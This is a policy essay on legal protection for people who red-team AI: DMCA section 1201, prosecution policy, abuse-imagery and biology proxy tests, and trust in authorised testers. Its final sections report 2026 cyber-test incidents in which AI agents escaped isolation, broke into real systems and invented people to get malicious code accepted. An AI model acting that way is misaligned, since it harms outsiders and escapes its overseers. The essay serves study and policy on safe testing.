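*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, makes the case for protecting good-faith testers. It argues that outsiders find faults that developers and their invited testers miss. For example, independent researchers have found that safeguards can fail in languages with little training data, and that customers can use a developer's own retraining service to remove a model's safeguards without the developer noticing. These models were already public, so the developers had had the first chance to find both problems.

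Some developers run access programmes for outside researchers. Longpre and his co-authors consider these a poor substitute, because the company chooses whom to admit and may favour people who share its outlook. They report that applicants sometimes hear nothing back, and that researchers have "a strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. These complaints come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, so they show what a group of experienced testers believed in early 2024, but not how often companies turned good researchers away.

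Researchers who fear losing their accounts may also choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images. If many do, image generators, the models that matter most for abuse imagery, get too little outside scrutiny.

Under one proposal, developers would make two promises to good-faith researchers who follow their rules for reporting flaws. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against them. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend their accounts. The second may matter more in practice, because a researcher without an account can't test the model, even if they are legally protected.

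A developer can't easily tell from a prompt whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. The co-authors therefore suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or that developers could give suspended users a proper appeal. With vouching, protection would again depend partly on a researcher's connections, although the developer would no longer choose whom to protect.

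These promises would bind only the developers that made them. Researchers who wanted a rule for every company turned to copyright law.

### What section 1201 forbids, and whom it exempts

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) bans circumventing a technical lock that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Congress mainly wanted to stop piracy. But copyright also protects software, so the ban can apply to a researcher who breaks a lock to look for flaws in a car or a medical device, even if nothing they do afterwards infringes copyright.

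Some exemptions from the ban on circumvention are permanent. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who directs the Copyright Office. Petitioners must prove that the ban is stopping people from using works lawfully, or probably will within the next three years. An exemption then lasts until the next round, when its supporters must ask for renewal. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. For the ninth, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended more than two dozen.

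One of the temporary exemptions protects good-faith security research. Nobody has to apply to use it, but researchers must meet several conditions:

- They must work on a device that they acquired lawfully, or on someone else's computer with the permission of its owner or operator.
- They must break the lock solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to people.
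- They must use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

A student at home can meet these conditions as well as a large company can, at least when the device is a router on their desk. The conditions are harder to meet for a chatbot because it usually runs on the developer's servers, so the researcher would need permission from the company whose product they want to criticise. It is also unclear whether a "security flaw" includes a model's willingness to give racist answers or draw illegal images.

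### The 2024 attempt to add AI research

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who find flaws in their systems, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such work, supported him and asked for a broader exemption. The Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) describes the final request as covering good-faith research into AI trustworthiness, "not limited to security or safety". The Council's examples included manipulating a model into producing synthetic child abuse material. The exemption would have removed any copyright obstacle to that test, but the tester could still have gone to prison for making the image.

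The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024, stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. According to HackerOne (2025), the department supported extending exemptions to researchers who test generative AI to find and reduce bias. Its support is striking because an exemption would have removed a charge that its own prosecutors could bring.

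The opponents included app developers, copyright owners and the bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They had three main objections:

- The exemption was too broad. Manufacturers are adding AI to televisions and disc players, so people might use it as an excuse to break copy protection.
- Its supporters had not identified a lock that they needed to break. Their real problem was with companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office can't waive.
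- It was too early, since Congress and federal agencies were still working out rules for AI.

The objection about breadth was fair, given the wording supporters had proposed. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, responded by considering only generative AI systems that people use online. The remaining question was whether researchers were bypassing any digital locks.

### Why the Register refused

Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably infringed no copyright. She still recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, because she found that section 1201 was not stopping the researchers. She concluded that their usual methods probably did not break it. They mostly feared losing their accounts, which a company can close whether or not copyright law protects the user.

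| What the researcher does | Does it break section 1201, in the Register's view? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | No | Logging in with a valid password does not bypass the login system |
| Hacks the login system | Possibly | A login system is a standard example of a lock that controls access |
| Spaces out requests, or switches internet addresses, to avoid a usage limit | Probably not | Users comply with the limit by holding back, not by supplying a key |
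| Writes a jailbreak prompt, worded to get past the safeguards | Probably not | The system appears to process it like any other prompt |
| Retrains the model to weaken its safeguards | Probably not | Even harmless retraining can weaken them by accident |

Her view of jailbreak prompts matters most, because so much red teaming depends on them. A lock in the legal sense requires a key, such as a password, whereas a chatbot's filters let through an almost endless variety of prompts. The filters also make many mistakes. One study the U.S. Copyright Office considered found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

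The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, agreed with her about accounts and usage limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought a researcher who tricked the model into revealing them would be circumventing a lock.

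NTIA therefore supported an exemption and wanted to drop the requirement to get the operator's permission. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about letting people test on servers they had no legal right to use. Running a large AI model is expensive, and she thought the cost of unauthorised tests might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

NTIA and Perlmutter also disagreed about the evidence. NTIA believed researchers who said that section 1201 deterred them, separately from the risk to their accounts. Perlmutter wanted an example of a project abandoned because of section 1201 and found none. One team had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. The image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted images, but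 he opened two more accounts and finished his project. Perlmutter saw no sign in either case that section 1201 had deterred anyone.

Her standard of proof seems strict, since researchers rarely document the projects they never start. But she was right about Southen, because an exemption would not have made Midjourney restore his account.

Perlmutter also worried that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar research outside it was illegal. Any safe harbour carries this risk where the law is unsettled. The people it covers gain certainty, but prosecutors may find it easier to argue that everyone else is breaking the law.

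The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the Office, said refusing the AI security research exemption was not a judgement on the research itself and that Congress or other agencies might want to act (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

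### Why supporters still called it a partial win

Losing on these grounds helped researchers. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that researchers banned by AI companies sometimes open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue their work, and had worried that this might be illegal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a researcher threatened with legal action over such methods can now cite the Register's reasoning.

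Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that people had often used the Act to retaliate against security researchers. He said good-faith researchers could now use the methods the Register discussed "without fear of reprisal" under the Act.

That is too optimistic, because Perlmutter described the evidence as thin in places and said only that section 1201 was unlikely to apply. A court might disagree about jailbreaks, as NTIA did. The Center also warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security is probably still illegal, and that some methods may violate other anti-hacking laws.

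### What could change in 2027

Researchers had until 24 August 2026 to request an exemption in the next round. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), names only Class 8, which concerns repair, so it is unclear from the overview whether any of the other nine covers AI research.

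Supporters of each proposed class of exemption have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The existing exemption for security research seems likely to be renewed, because the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

If AI research is one of the ten classes, its supporters will need better evidence than they had in 2024, ideally from someone who dropped a study because of legal advice about section 1201. The timetable is also slow for this field. If a new testing method in 2028 involves breaking a digital lock and no exemption covers it, researchers may have to wait until late 2030 for permission.

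### Why prosecutors' discretion is weaker than a defence

Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging people for good-faith security research gives them some protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* quotes the department's definition of such research, which closely resembles the conditions of the copyright exemption but doesn't require the owner's permission. The policy can therefore help the outsiders who most need protection.

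A statutory defence would still protect good-faith testers better than the federal prosecution policy does. A defendant can put a defence to a judge or jury, whereas the policy only guides prosecutors. If a prosecutor decides that a researcher acted in bad faith, the researcher can't make a court enforce the policy. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a state can bring charges under its own hacking law and a company can still sue.

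The policy's focus on security also causes problems for AI testers. A researcher who gets a chatbot to discriminate against job applicants has found a serious fault, but perhaps not a security flaw. After the 2024 ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI. A year later, HackerOne told the White House science office that the policy still did not explicitly cover red teaming for harms unrelated to security.

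An advantage of discretion is that prosecutors can recognise honest research that does not quite fit a definition. For a researcher who has only tricked a chatbot into giving biased answers, the remaining risk of prosecution may be small enough to accept.

For abuse imagery, few employers would accept it. The penalties are severe, and prosecutors can charge an old offence after a new administration has withdrawn the policy. A tester would also need similar assurances from prosecutors in every state whose law might apply. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-made or computer-edited abuse imagery, according to a count in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

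### What a company can and cannot permit

HackerOne tried to fill the gap privately in January 2026 by launching the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard framework that companies can use to authorise outsiders to test their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to offer AI researchers protections similar to those in the Justice Department's policy, including for work on AI safety and unintended behaviour.

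A developer that agrees to a test of its own software can remove much of the legal risk, because circumvention is defined as acting "without the authority of the copyright owner" and the federal hacking law also depends on whether access was authorised. The developer can also agree not to suspend the tester's accounts, which would deal with the obstacle that Perlmutter identified.

The companies with the weakest safeguards have little reason to join, which is also a problem with voluntary testing in the UK. A developer also can't give testers permission to make or keep abuse imagery. The ban protects children, so the developer has no right to waive it.

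### Would a safe harbour work for abuse imagery?

Only legislation could make these tests lawful, which is why Pfefferkorn has called for a narrow safe harbour in federal law. A federal statute would exempt testers from the offences that a state can't waive. A developer could also start testing as soon as it met the conditions, without the wait for ministers that holds up the UK scheme.

OpenAI published its own proposal in April 2026. The company wants states to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse imagery, preserve evidence, and carry out safety research and red teaming. It also wants federal policymakers to work with the Justice Department to protect good-faith red teaming that involves images. The federal protection could be a new statute, a charging policy or an agreement with particular companies, but only a statute would give testers a defence they could rely on in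 court.

OpenAI wrote that the state safe harbour should not protect "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Excluding negligence makes sense. But testers need protection because making the images is unlawful, so a legislature that copied the exclusion of unlawful conduct literally would defeat the safe harbour's purpose. A workable statute would have to list the offences it covers, as the UK's section 112 does.

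OpenAI's proposed safe harbour appears to protect only companies, since OpenAI introduces it as protection for "providers" and does not mention independent researchers. The same document asks states to make clear that attempting to produce abuse imagery is a crime, even if the model refuses the prompt. If a state adopted both ideas as written, a developer's staff could lawfully test its model, but a university researcher who typed the same prompt could be prosecuted.

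Longpre and his co-authors want to protect outside testers, as does HackerOne, but both rely on companies' promises, which can't change criminal law. OpenAI's proposal could change that law, but it seems to leave outside testers unprotected. Pfefferkorn has mainly described the difficulties of people who red-team for a company.

Politicians have good reason to be wary of a wider safe harbour, because offenders could claim to be researchers. In computer security, conduct often reveals motive, since an honest researcher reports a flaw while a criminal sells it or demands money. With abuse imagery, an honest tester and an offender may have the same files. An offender could also prepare a cover story by keeping a log of prompts and occasionally reporting a weakness to a developer.

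A legislature could make this harder by requiring the defendant to prove good faith. It could also set conditions that are difficult to fake after an arrest. For example, testers might have to:

- file a written plan before they start, with a limit on the number of images
- use an isolated computer that records every prompt and every time someone opens a file
- avoid using the likeness of any real child
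- report the results and delete the images by a fixed deadline.

If the safe harbour covered only people who filed a test plan in advance, a person with a private collection of abuse imagery and no filed plan would have no defence. But someone would have to receive the plans, and would presumably want the power to stop a test that looked suspicious. The safe harbour would then work much like the UK's notification rules for pathogens.

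Notification of this kind seems a better choice for the US than a safe harbour that anyone can claim after the fact. It would let qualified outsiders test without waiting for an official to select them, and would give the police a record to check. But it would discourage some honest researchers, who may not want their names on a government list of people who generate abuse imagery.

The case for letting everyone test is also weaker here than in computer security. More testers would mean more copies of the images and more chances of a leak. Outsiders are particularly good at finding new ways past safeguards, and they can often show that a method works without making anything illegal. Someone who finds that an image filter fails in a certain language could demonstrate the failure with lawful violent images and leave a legally protected tester to check whether the same method produces abuse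 imagery.

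## Making no exception and relying on substitute tests

A substitute test measures a harmless stand-in for the prohibited act and infers the capability from it. An outsider who finds that an image filter fails on lawful violent pictures has run one. If such tests were reliable enough, nobody would have to make illegal images to learn whether a model can produce them, and governments could leave their prohibitions unchanged. US developers already depend on substitutes, if they test for abuse imagery at all.

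### The case for keeping the ban

Direct testing would create a lot of the material that the law exists to prevent. If 20 developers each tested four versions of a model a year, with 10,000 attempts per version and a 1% success rate, they would produce 8,000 illegal images a year. That is more than the 5,560 AI-made images and videos that the IWF found in the first ten months of 2025. The test images would be stored on secure computers instead of circulating among offenders, but staff could copy them or hackers could steal them. Some might also resemble real children whose photographs were in the training data.

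Somebody also has to look at the images, and Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. They note that such harm to content moderators, police and data labellers is well documented. Software can blur images and score many of them automatically, but they think that testing image generators properly still requires people, because unusual prompts often defeat the safeguards.

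An exception also gives offenders an excuse. Requiring prior authorisation largely deals with this, but the law is still less simple than a rule that nobody outside law enforcement may make these images for any reason.

For pathogens the argument is stronger still, because a successful direct test would leave a novice holding a dangerous virus.

Developers might also learn enough without trying to generate abuse imagery. A company that knows its image generator can draw both children and nudity could assume that the generator can combine them, and design its safeguards accordingly. The Technology Coalition argues that testing with lawful content still gives "meaningful insight" into a system's weaknesses, but admits that the legal limits restrict what the tests can reveal.

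### What a substitute test has to get right

Success on a substitute test must predict the prohibited capability, and the result must be able to change a decision, such as whether to release the model.

What a developer can learn from a substitute test depends on whether it is easier or harder than the prohibited task. A model that fails an easier test probably can't do the prohibited task either, but passing proves little. With a harder test, a pass is alarming, while a failure proves little. Most substitutes are probably easier, because their designers remove the dangerous parts, which are often the difficult ones. They should therefore be better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones.

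A substitute test can mislead even if it looks well chosen. The figures below are invented and describe 100 models, 20 of which have the prohibited capability.

| Result of the substitute test | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No alarm | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This test classifies 84 of the 100 models correctly, four more than a developer would by assuming, without any test, that every model was safe. It misses eight of the 20 dangerous models, and eight of the 20 models it flags are safe.

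Developers would not notice the test's errors, because the law stops them from filling in the two middle columns. They would see only that the test flagged 20 models and cleared 80, the same totals a perfect test would have given. Running the substitute on more models would not expose its errors either, because that takes independent evidence of what the models can do.

Developers often leave the second condition vague, though it sounds easier to meet than the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one provider for listing biology tests without setting the scores that would trigger safeguards. Without those scores, a company can explain away almost any result.

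Substitute tests sometimes change decisions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran trials of how far Claude helped novices with tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, and that the results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that a later assessment led Anthropic to apply equivalent safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8. It is hard to know whether these decisions were right, because nobody tested the models' help on a real weapon.

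### Lawful stand-ins for abuse imagery

Testers can check whether a model depicts the lawful components of abuse imagery and how well it combines harmless ones, then infer whether it could produce the prohibited combination.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could prevent abuse imagery by removing pictures of children from the training data, using images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse imagery. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the children, and models trained on the filtered data needed only a few more attempts to produce the stand-in than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models kept on a company's own servers and none to open-weight models.

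The filter was supposed to leave the model unable to draw children, and it failed. This was a good use of a substitute test, because it showed that the defence was weak without anyone needing an illegal image. A reassuring result would have been harder to trust, because the substitute covers only some of the ways a child can appear in a picture.

Creţu and colleagues chose glasses as the substitute because generating a child wearing glasses, like generating abuse imagery, requires a model to combine concepts. They acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex and that a model's ability may differ between the two. They could not check this because making abuse images for comparison would have been illegal where they work. Even the harmless test was awkward to score, because the people judging the pictures did not always agree on whether they showed a child wearing glasses.

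A harmless stand-in also can't measure how well the safeguards work. A filter that blocks abuse imagery should not react to glasses, so the test shows roughly what a model could draw if its safeguards failed, but not how often they would fail. Developers need the failure rate to check whether a fix has worked.

The nearest thing to a validation is *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn. They studied the small add-on files that people use to specialise an open-weight image model. Their software runs the modified model on random noise and records its internal activity without producing a picture. A classifier then estimates from that activity whether the add-on was trained on abuse imagery.

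The researchers checked the classifier against 126 real add-ons specialised for abuse imagery, spread across three image models. The files stayed throughout with organisations that had legal authority to hold them. The classifier flagged all 126. It also flagged up to about 4% of the other add-ons, depending on the image model and the type of content. Some of those flags may have been correct, because a few of the adult-content add-ons could have been trained partly on abuse images.

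These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. One of the three image models had only 18 abuse add-ons, and a classifier that misses 15% of them would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried only one way of disguising the files, and they expect that other methods may need new defences.

A bigger limitation is that their test detects only whether someone has trained an add-on on abuse imagery, which is narrower than what most developers would want to know. A company about to release an ordinary image generator wants to know whether the generator could produce such imagery as it stands, and the researchers leave that for future work.

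The study still supports the case against exceptions, because it checked a substitute against real abuse imagery without creating any new images. But the check was possible only because some organisations could lawfully hold the prohibited files.

### What harmless laboratory work showed

Biologists can get closer to the prohibited act, since making a dangerous virus takes many of the same skills as making a harmless one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and nobody taught either group the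 techniques.

The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy, and it carried a gene for a fluorescent protein.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of the smaller steps that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22.

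Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from the trial's five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift, but it can't exclude a smaller one that would still be worrying. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The observed rates were much lower, and the researchers calculate that, at those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

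The tasks were easier than a real attempt to make a weapon, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants could do the steps as separate exercises. If most novices failed under these conditions, a lone novice with a mid-2025 model would probably have struggled to make a weapon. The result is less informative about a trained biologist or a group that pools its skills, and a dangerous virus may need techniques that the harmless one does not. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case.

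The models have also improved since then. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Many researchers think AI helps novices so little in the laboratory because novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. If wrong advice was also a cause, better models could remove part of the barrier even if novices became no more skilful.

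Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with those models, so it is unclear how much the better advice would help. A developer should not use the 2025 trial to clear a model released in 2026.

### What written tests leave out

Written tests are much quicker, so developers can repeat them for every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment went wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model's results. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their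 own specialities.

That comparison makes the model look more capable than it may be. The test requires selecting every correct statement in a list, so one wrong choice can make a mostly right answer count as wrong. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask coworkers for help as they would on the job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes 172 of the 279 questions because they depend on pictures, so the score it reports does not measure whether the model can interpret a photograph of an experiment.

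Zhang and colleagues also gave the test to novices. Those with only internet access scored 5.1%, while those who could also use AI scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Across eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, the researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. Only ten people did the written tasks.

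The laboratory trial used many of the same models, so weaker AI does not explain its much less dramatic results. The participants and tasks differed, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. Still, a written test probably leaves out much of what makes laboratory work hard. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice at the bench may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

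A low score on a written test would still be reassuring, but low scores are becoming less common. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that most of the models tested exceeded the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge. It also notes that GPT-4 scored 60–75% on a test of hazardous knowledge, while earlier human studies found no significant uplift from a range of models. Once nearly every model exceeds the threshold, the test can't distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

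Researchers can design better substitutes. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends testing each step on a path to harm and using a program, rather than human judgement, to score what the model produces. Chan and colleagues describe a partial check of this approach. A laboratory robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled harmless DNA correctly in three experiments. A good score on that task can therefore carry over to the laboratory, but a person might still be unable to complete the whole path, since problems may arise between the steps.

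Meta acknowledges a similar gap in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which says that the company's private tests on harmful biological agents, or deliberate proxies for them, cover only knowledge and experimental design. The NNSA's artificial nuclear prompts are narrower still, since they tested only a classifier.

### Would the prohibited test change the decision?

The dispute over exceptions is about whether direct tests would change the conclusion often enough to justify their risks. In the invented table, direct tests would correct 16 of the 100 verdicts. If the developers would add the same safeguards to every model anyway, the corrections would achieve nothing. But if they were about to release the eight missed models as open weights, direct tests could prevent serious harm.

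The direct test is probably not worth doing for dangerous viruses. Researchers could instead repeat the harmless trial with 2026 models, more participants and people who have some training. This would probably remove more uncertainty than switching to a real pathogen, and would not risk an outbreak.

The case for an exception is stronger for abuse imagery. Harmless substitute tests can't measure how often the safeguards fail, and nobody has shown that these tests predict what an ordinary image generator can do. But nobody has shown that direct tests would change developers' decisions either.

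Authorised testers could find out by running both kinds of test on the same models. The UK could host such a study once its regulations are in place. It might work as follows:

1. The developer runs the substitute test and records whether it would release, repair or withhold the model.
2. Authorised testers who don't know that result run the direct test on the same version of the model.
3. The developer sees the direct result and records whether its decision has changed.
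4. The testers publish the completed table of true and false alarms and the number of changed decisions, but not their methods.

The study would have to include models that the substitute test cleared, because any dangerous models it missed would be among them. If the direct tests found 30 models capable and the substitute had flagged all of them, the testers could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one in ten capable models. The 30 models would need to differ from one another, since versions of a single model would probably share the same weaknesses.

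Such a study would create far fewer images than routine direct testing. One image is enough to show that a model has the capability, so the testers could stop at the first success. Measuring how often safeguards fail would take more images, but the testers could limit that to a small sample of models.

If direct and substitute tests nearly always led to the same decision, ministers could limit direct testing to measuring safeguards and checking new kinds of model. If they often led to different decisions, US developers would be relying on substitutes that often give the wrong answer, and Congress would have a much stronger reason to permit direct testing.

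## Whether authorised testers can be trusted and stay independent

A comparison of direct and substitute tests would only be useful if the testers kept the images secure and published their results even when a developer disliked them. The UK does not appear to have authorised any testers yet, so the nearest evidence of how they might behave comes from cybersecurity. In 2026, several well-regarded organisations tested how well AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) could break into practice networks, and some of the agents targeted real systems.

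### The 2026 tests that reached outsiders

In these tests, an agent usually has to find data hidden on a practice network. Testers switch off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using the model for hacking, to see what it could do without them.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July after the company searched its own records, describes three more cases, all involving test environments run by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI and Meta have also each acknowledged a case involving Irregular, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In early August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* (2026)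 about a test it ran itself.

| Models under test | Who ran the test | What the parties had agreed | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic models | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Attacks on fictional companies, without internet access | Three organisations, and the owners of other systems that ran a malicious program |
| One OpenAI model and one Meta model | Irregular, for each company | Practice attacks, without internet access | A website and an outside online service |
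| Seven models, two of which misbehaved | AISI | Practice attacks, with internet access and without the developers' filters | An open-source software project, its maintainers and other users of the code-sharing site GitHub |
| An internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Practice attacks in an isolated environment | Hugging Face, and customers of two other services |

The most serious of Anthropic's three cases involved a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, Claude took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic believed, and had told the model, that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed anything.

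AISI had deliberately left the connection open. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July. It came from AISI's general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of the alert.

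The Hugging Face attack was much larger. Agents took control of parts of the platform's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the alert to a cyber test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, so they took the system offline and added restrictions. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

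Most of the testers have since tightened their procedures. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and restarted them under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. Testers who work with reduced safeguards should now:

- block internet access by default, and check this before every test
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
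- confirm that the task has a solution, since agents look for forbidden routes when it doesn't
- tell the model which systems and actions are off limits
- monitor each run live and end it if the agent goes out of scope.

AISI is also adding live monitoring, and its staff must now justify granting internet access, which used to be the default. OpenAI disabled the test, stopped all use of the research model and began rebuilding the isolation around its experiments. Irregular said it was writing a paper on good practice. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating its case in early August.

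### Did permission make the tests safe?

Everyone who ran these tests had permission to use the models without their usual filters, and AISI is also a government body. None of the published accounts suggests that a tester acted dishonestly, so stricter staff vetting would probably not have prevented the incidents. Checking the network connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular.

Such failures occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's agents had open internet access and some had faulty instructions that led them to think the task had no permitted solution. But even Anthropic's rate matters when developers run these tests many thousands of times.

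Tests of this kind are also riskier than ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A tester who wants to measure the underlying capability has to replace that protection with barriers outside the model.

AISI says it exists to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are widely used. That is a good reason to run the tests, but the software maintainer who had to deal with a group of invented people never agreed to take part.

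A test of an ordinary image generator should be easier to contain than a cyber test, because the generator can run on a computer with no network connection. The main danger is that someone will copy the files. But a tester might use an agent to write thousands of prompts or retrain a model, and the agent could then escape, as in the cyber tests, from a machine that holds illegal images. The UK regulations could require testers to prove before each run that the network connection is closed, and to report any escape by a fixed deadline. Anthropic had identified its three cases by 24 July but did not notify the organisations until 27 July, whereas a US laboratory that loses a dangerous pathogen must tell officials immediately.

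### A developer cannot consent for a third party

A developer can authorise a tester to attack the developer's own model and computers, but not anyone else's computers. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised unless someone entitled to control access to that computer has agreed to it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on authorisation. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular could settle which of them pays for a mistake, but it could not bind the three organisations. An authorisation under section 111 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 would not help either, because the offences listed in section 112 do not include computer misuse.

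The testers did not necessarily commit a crime, though. The basic UK offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and the US one requires intentional access. Anthropic's staff thought their models had no connection. AISI's staff knew that theirs had one, but had not told the models to target real people. In some runs Claude recognised in its written reasoning that a system was real and carried on anyway. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they would have to show what the people running the test knew. No court appears to have decided how these laws apply when an AI agent chooses the target.

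*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, argues that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. This is a politician's claim about a hypothetical hacker, and it doesn't settle who would be guilty when no human chose to attack.

Civil liability is a more realistic threat. A victim who sues for negligence does not have to prove intent, and could argue that a careful tester would have checked the connection. Each published incident strengthens that argument, and a tester in 2027 could hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. Victims may still struggle to recover purely financial losses, which courts often exclude from negligence claims.

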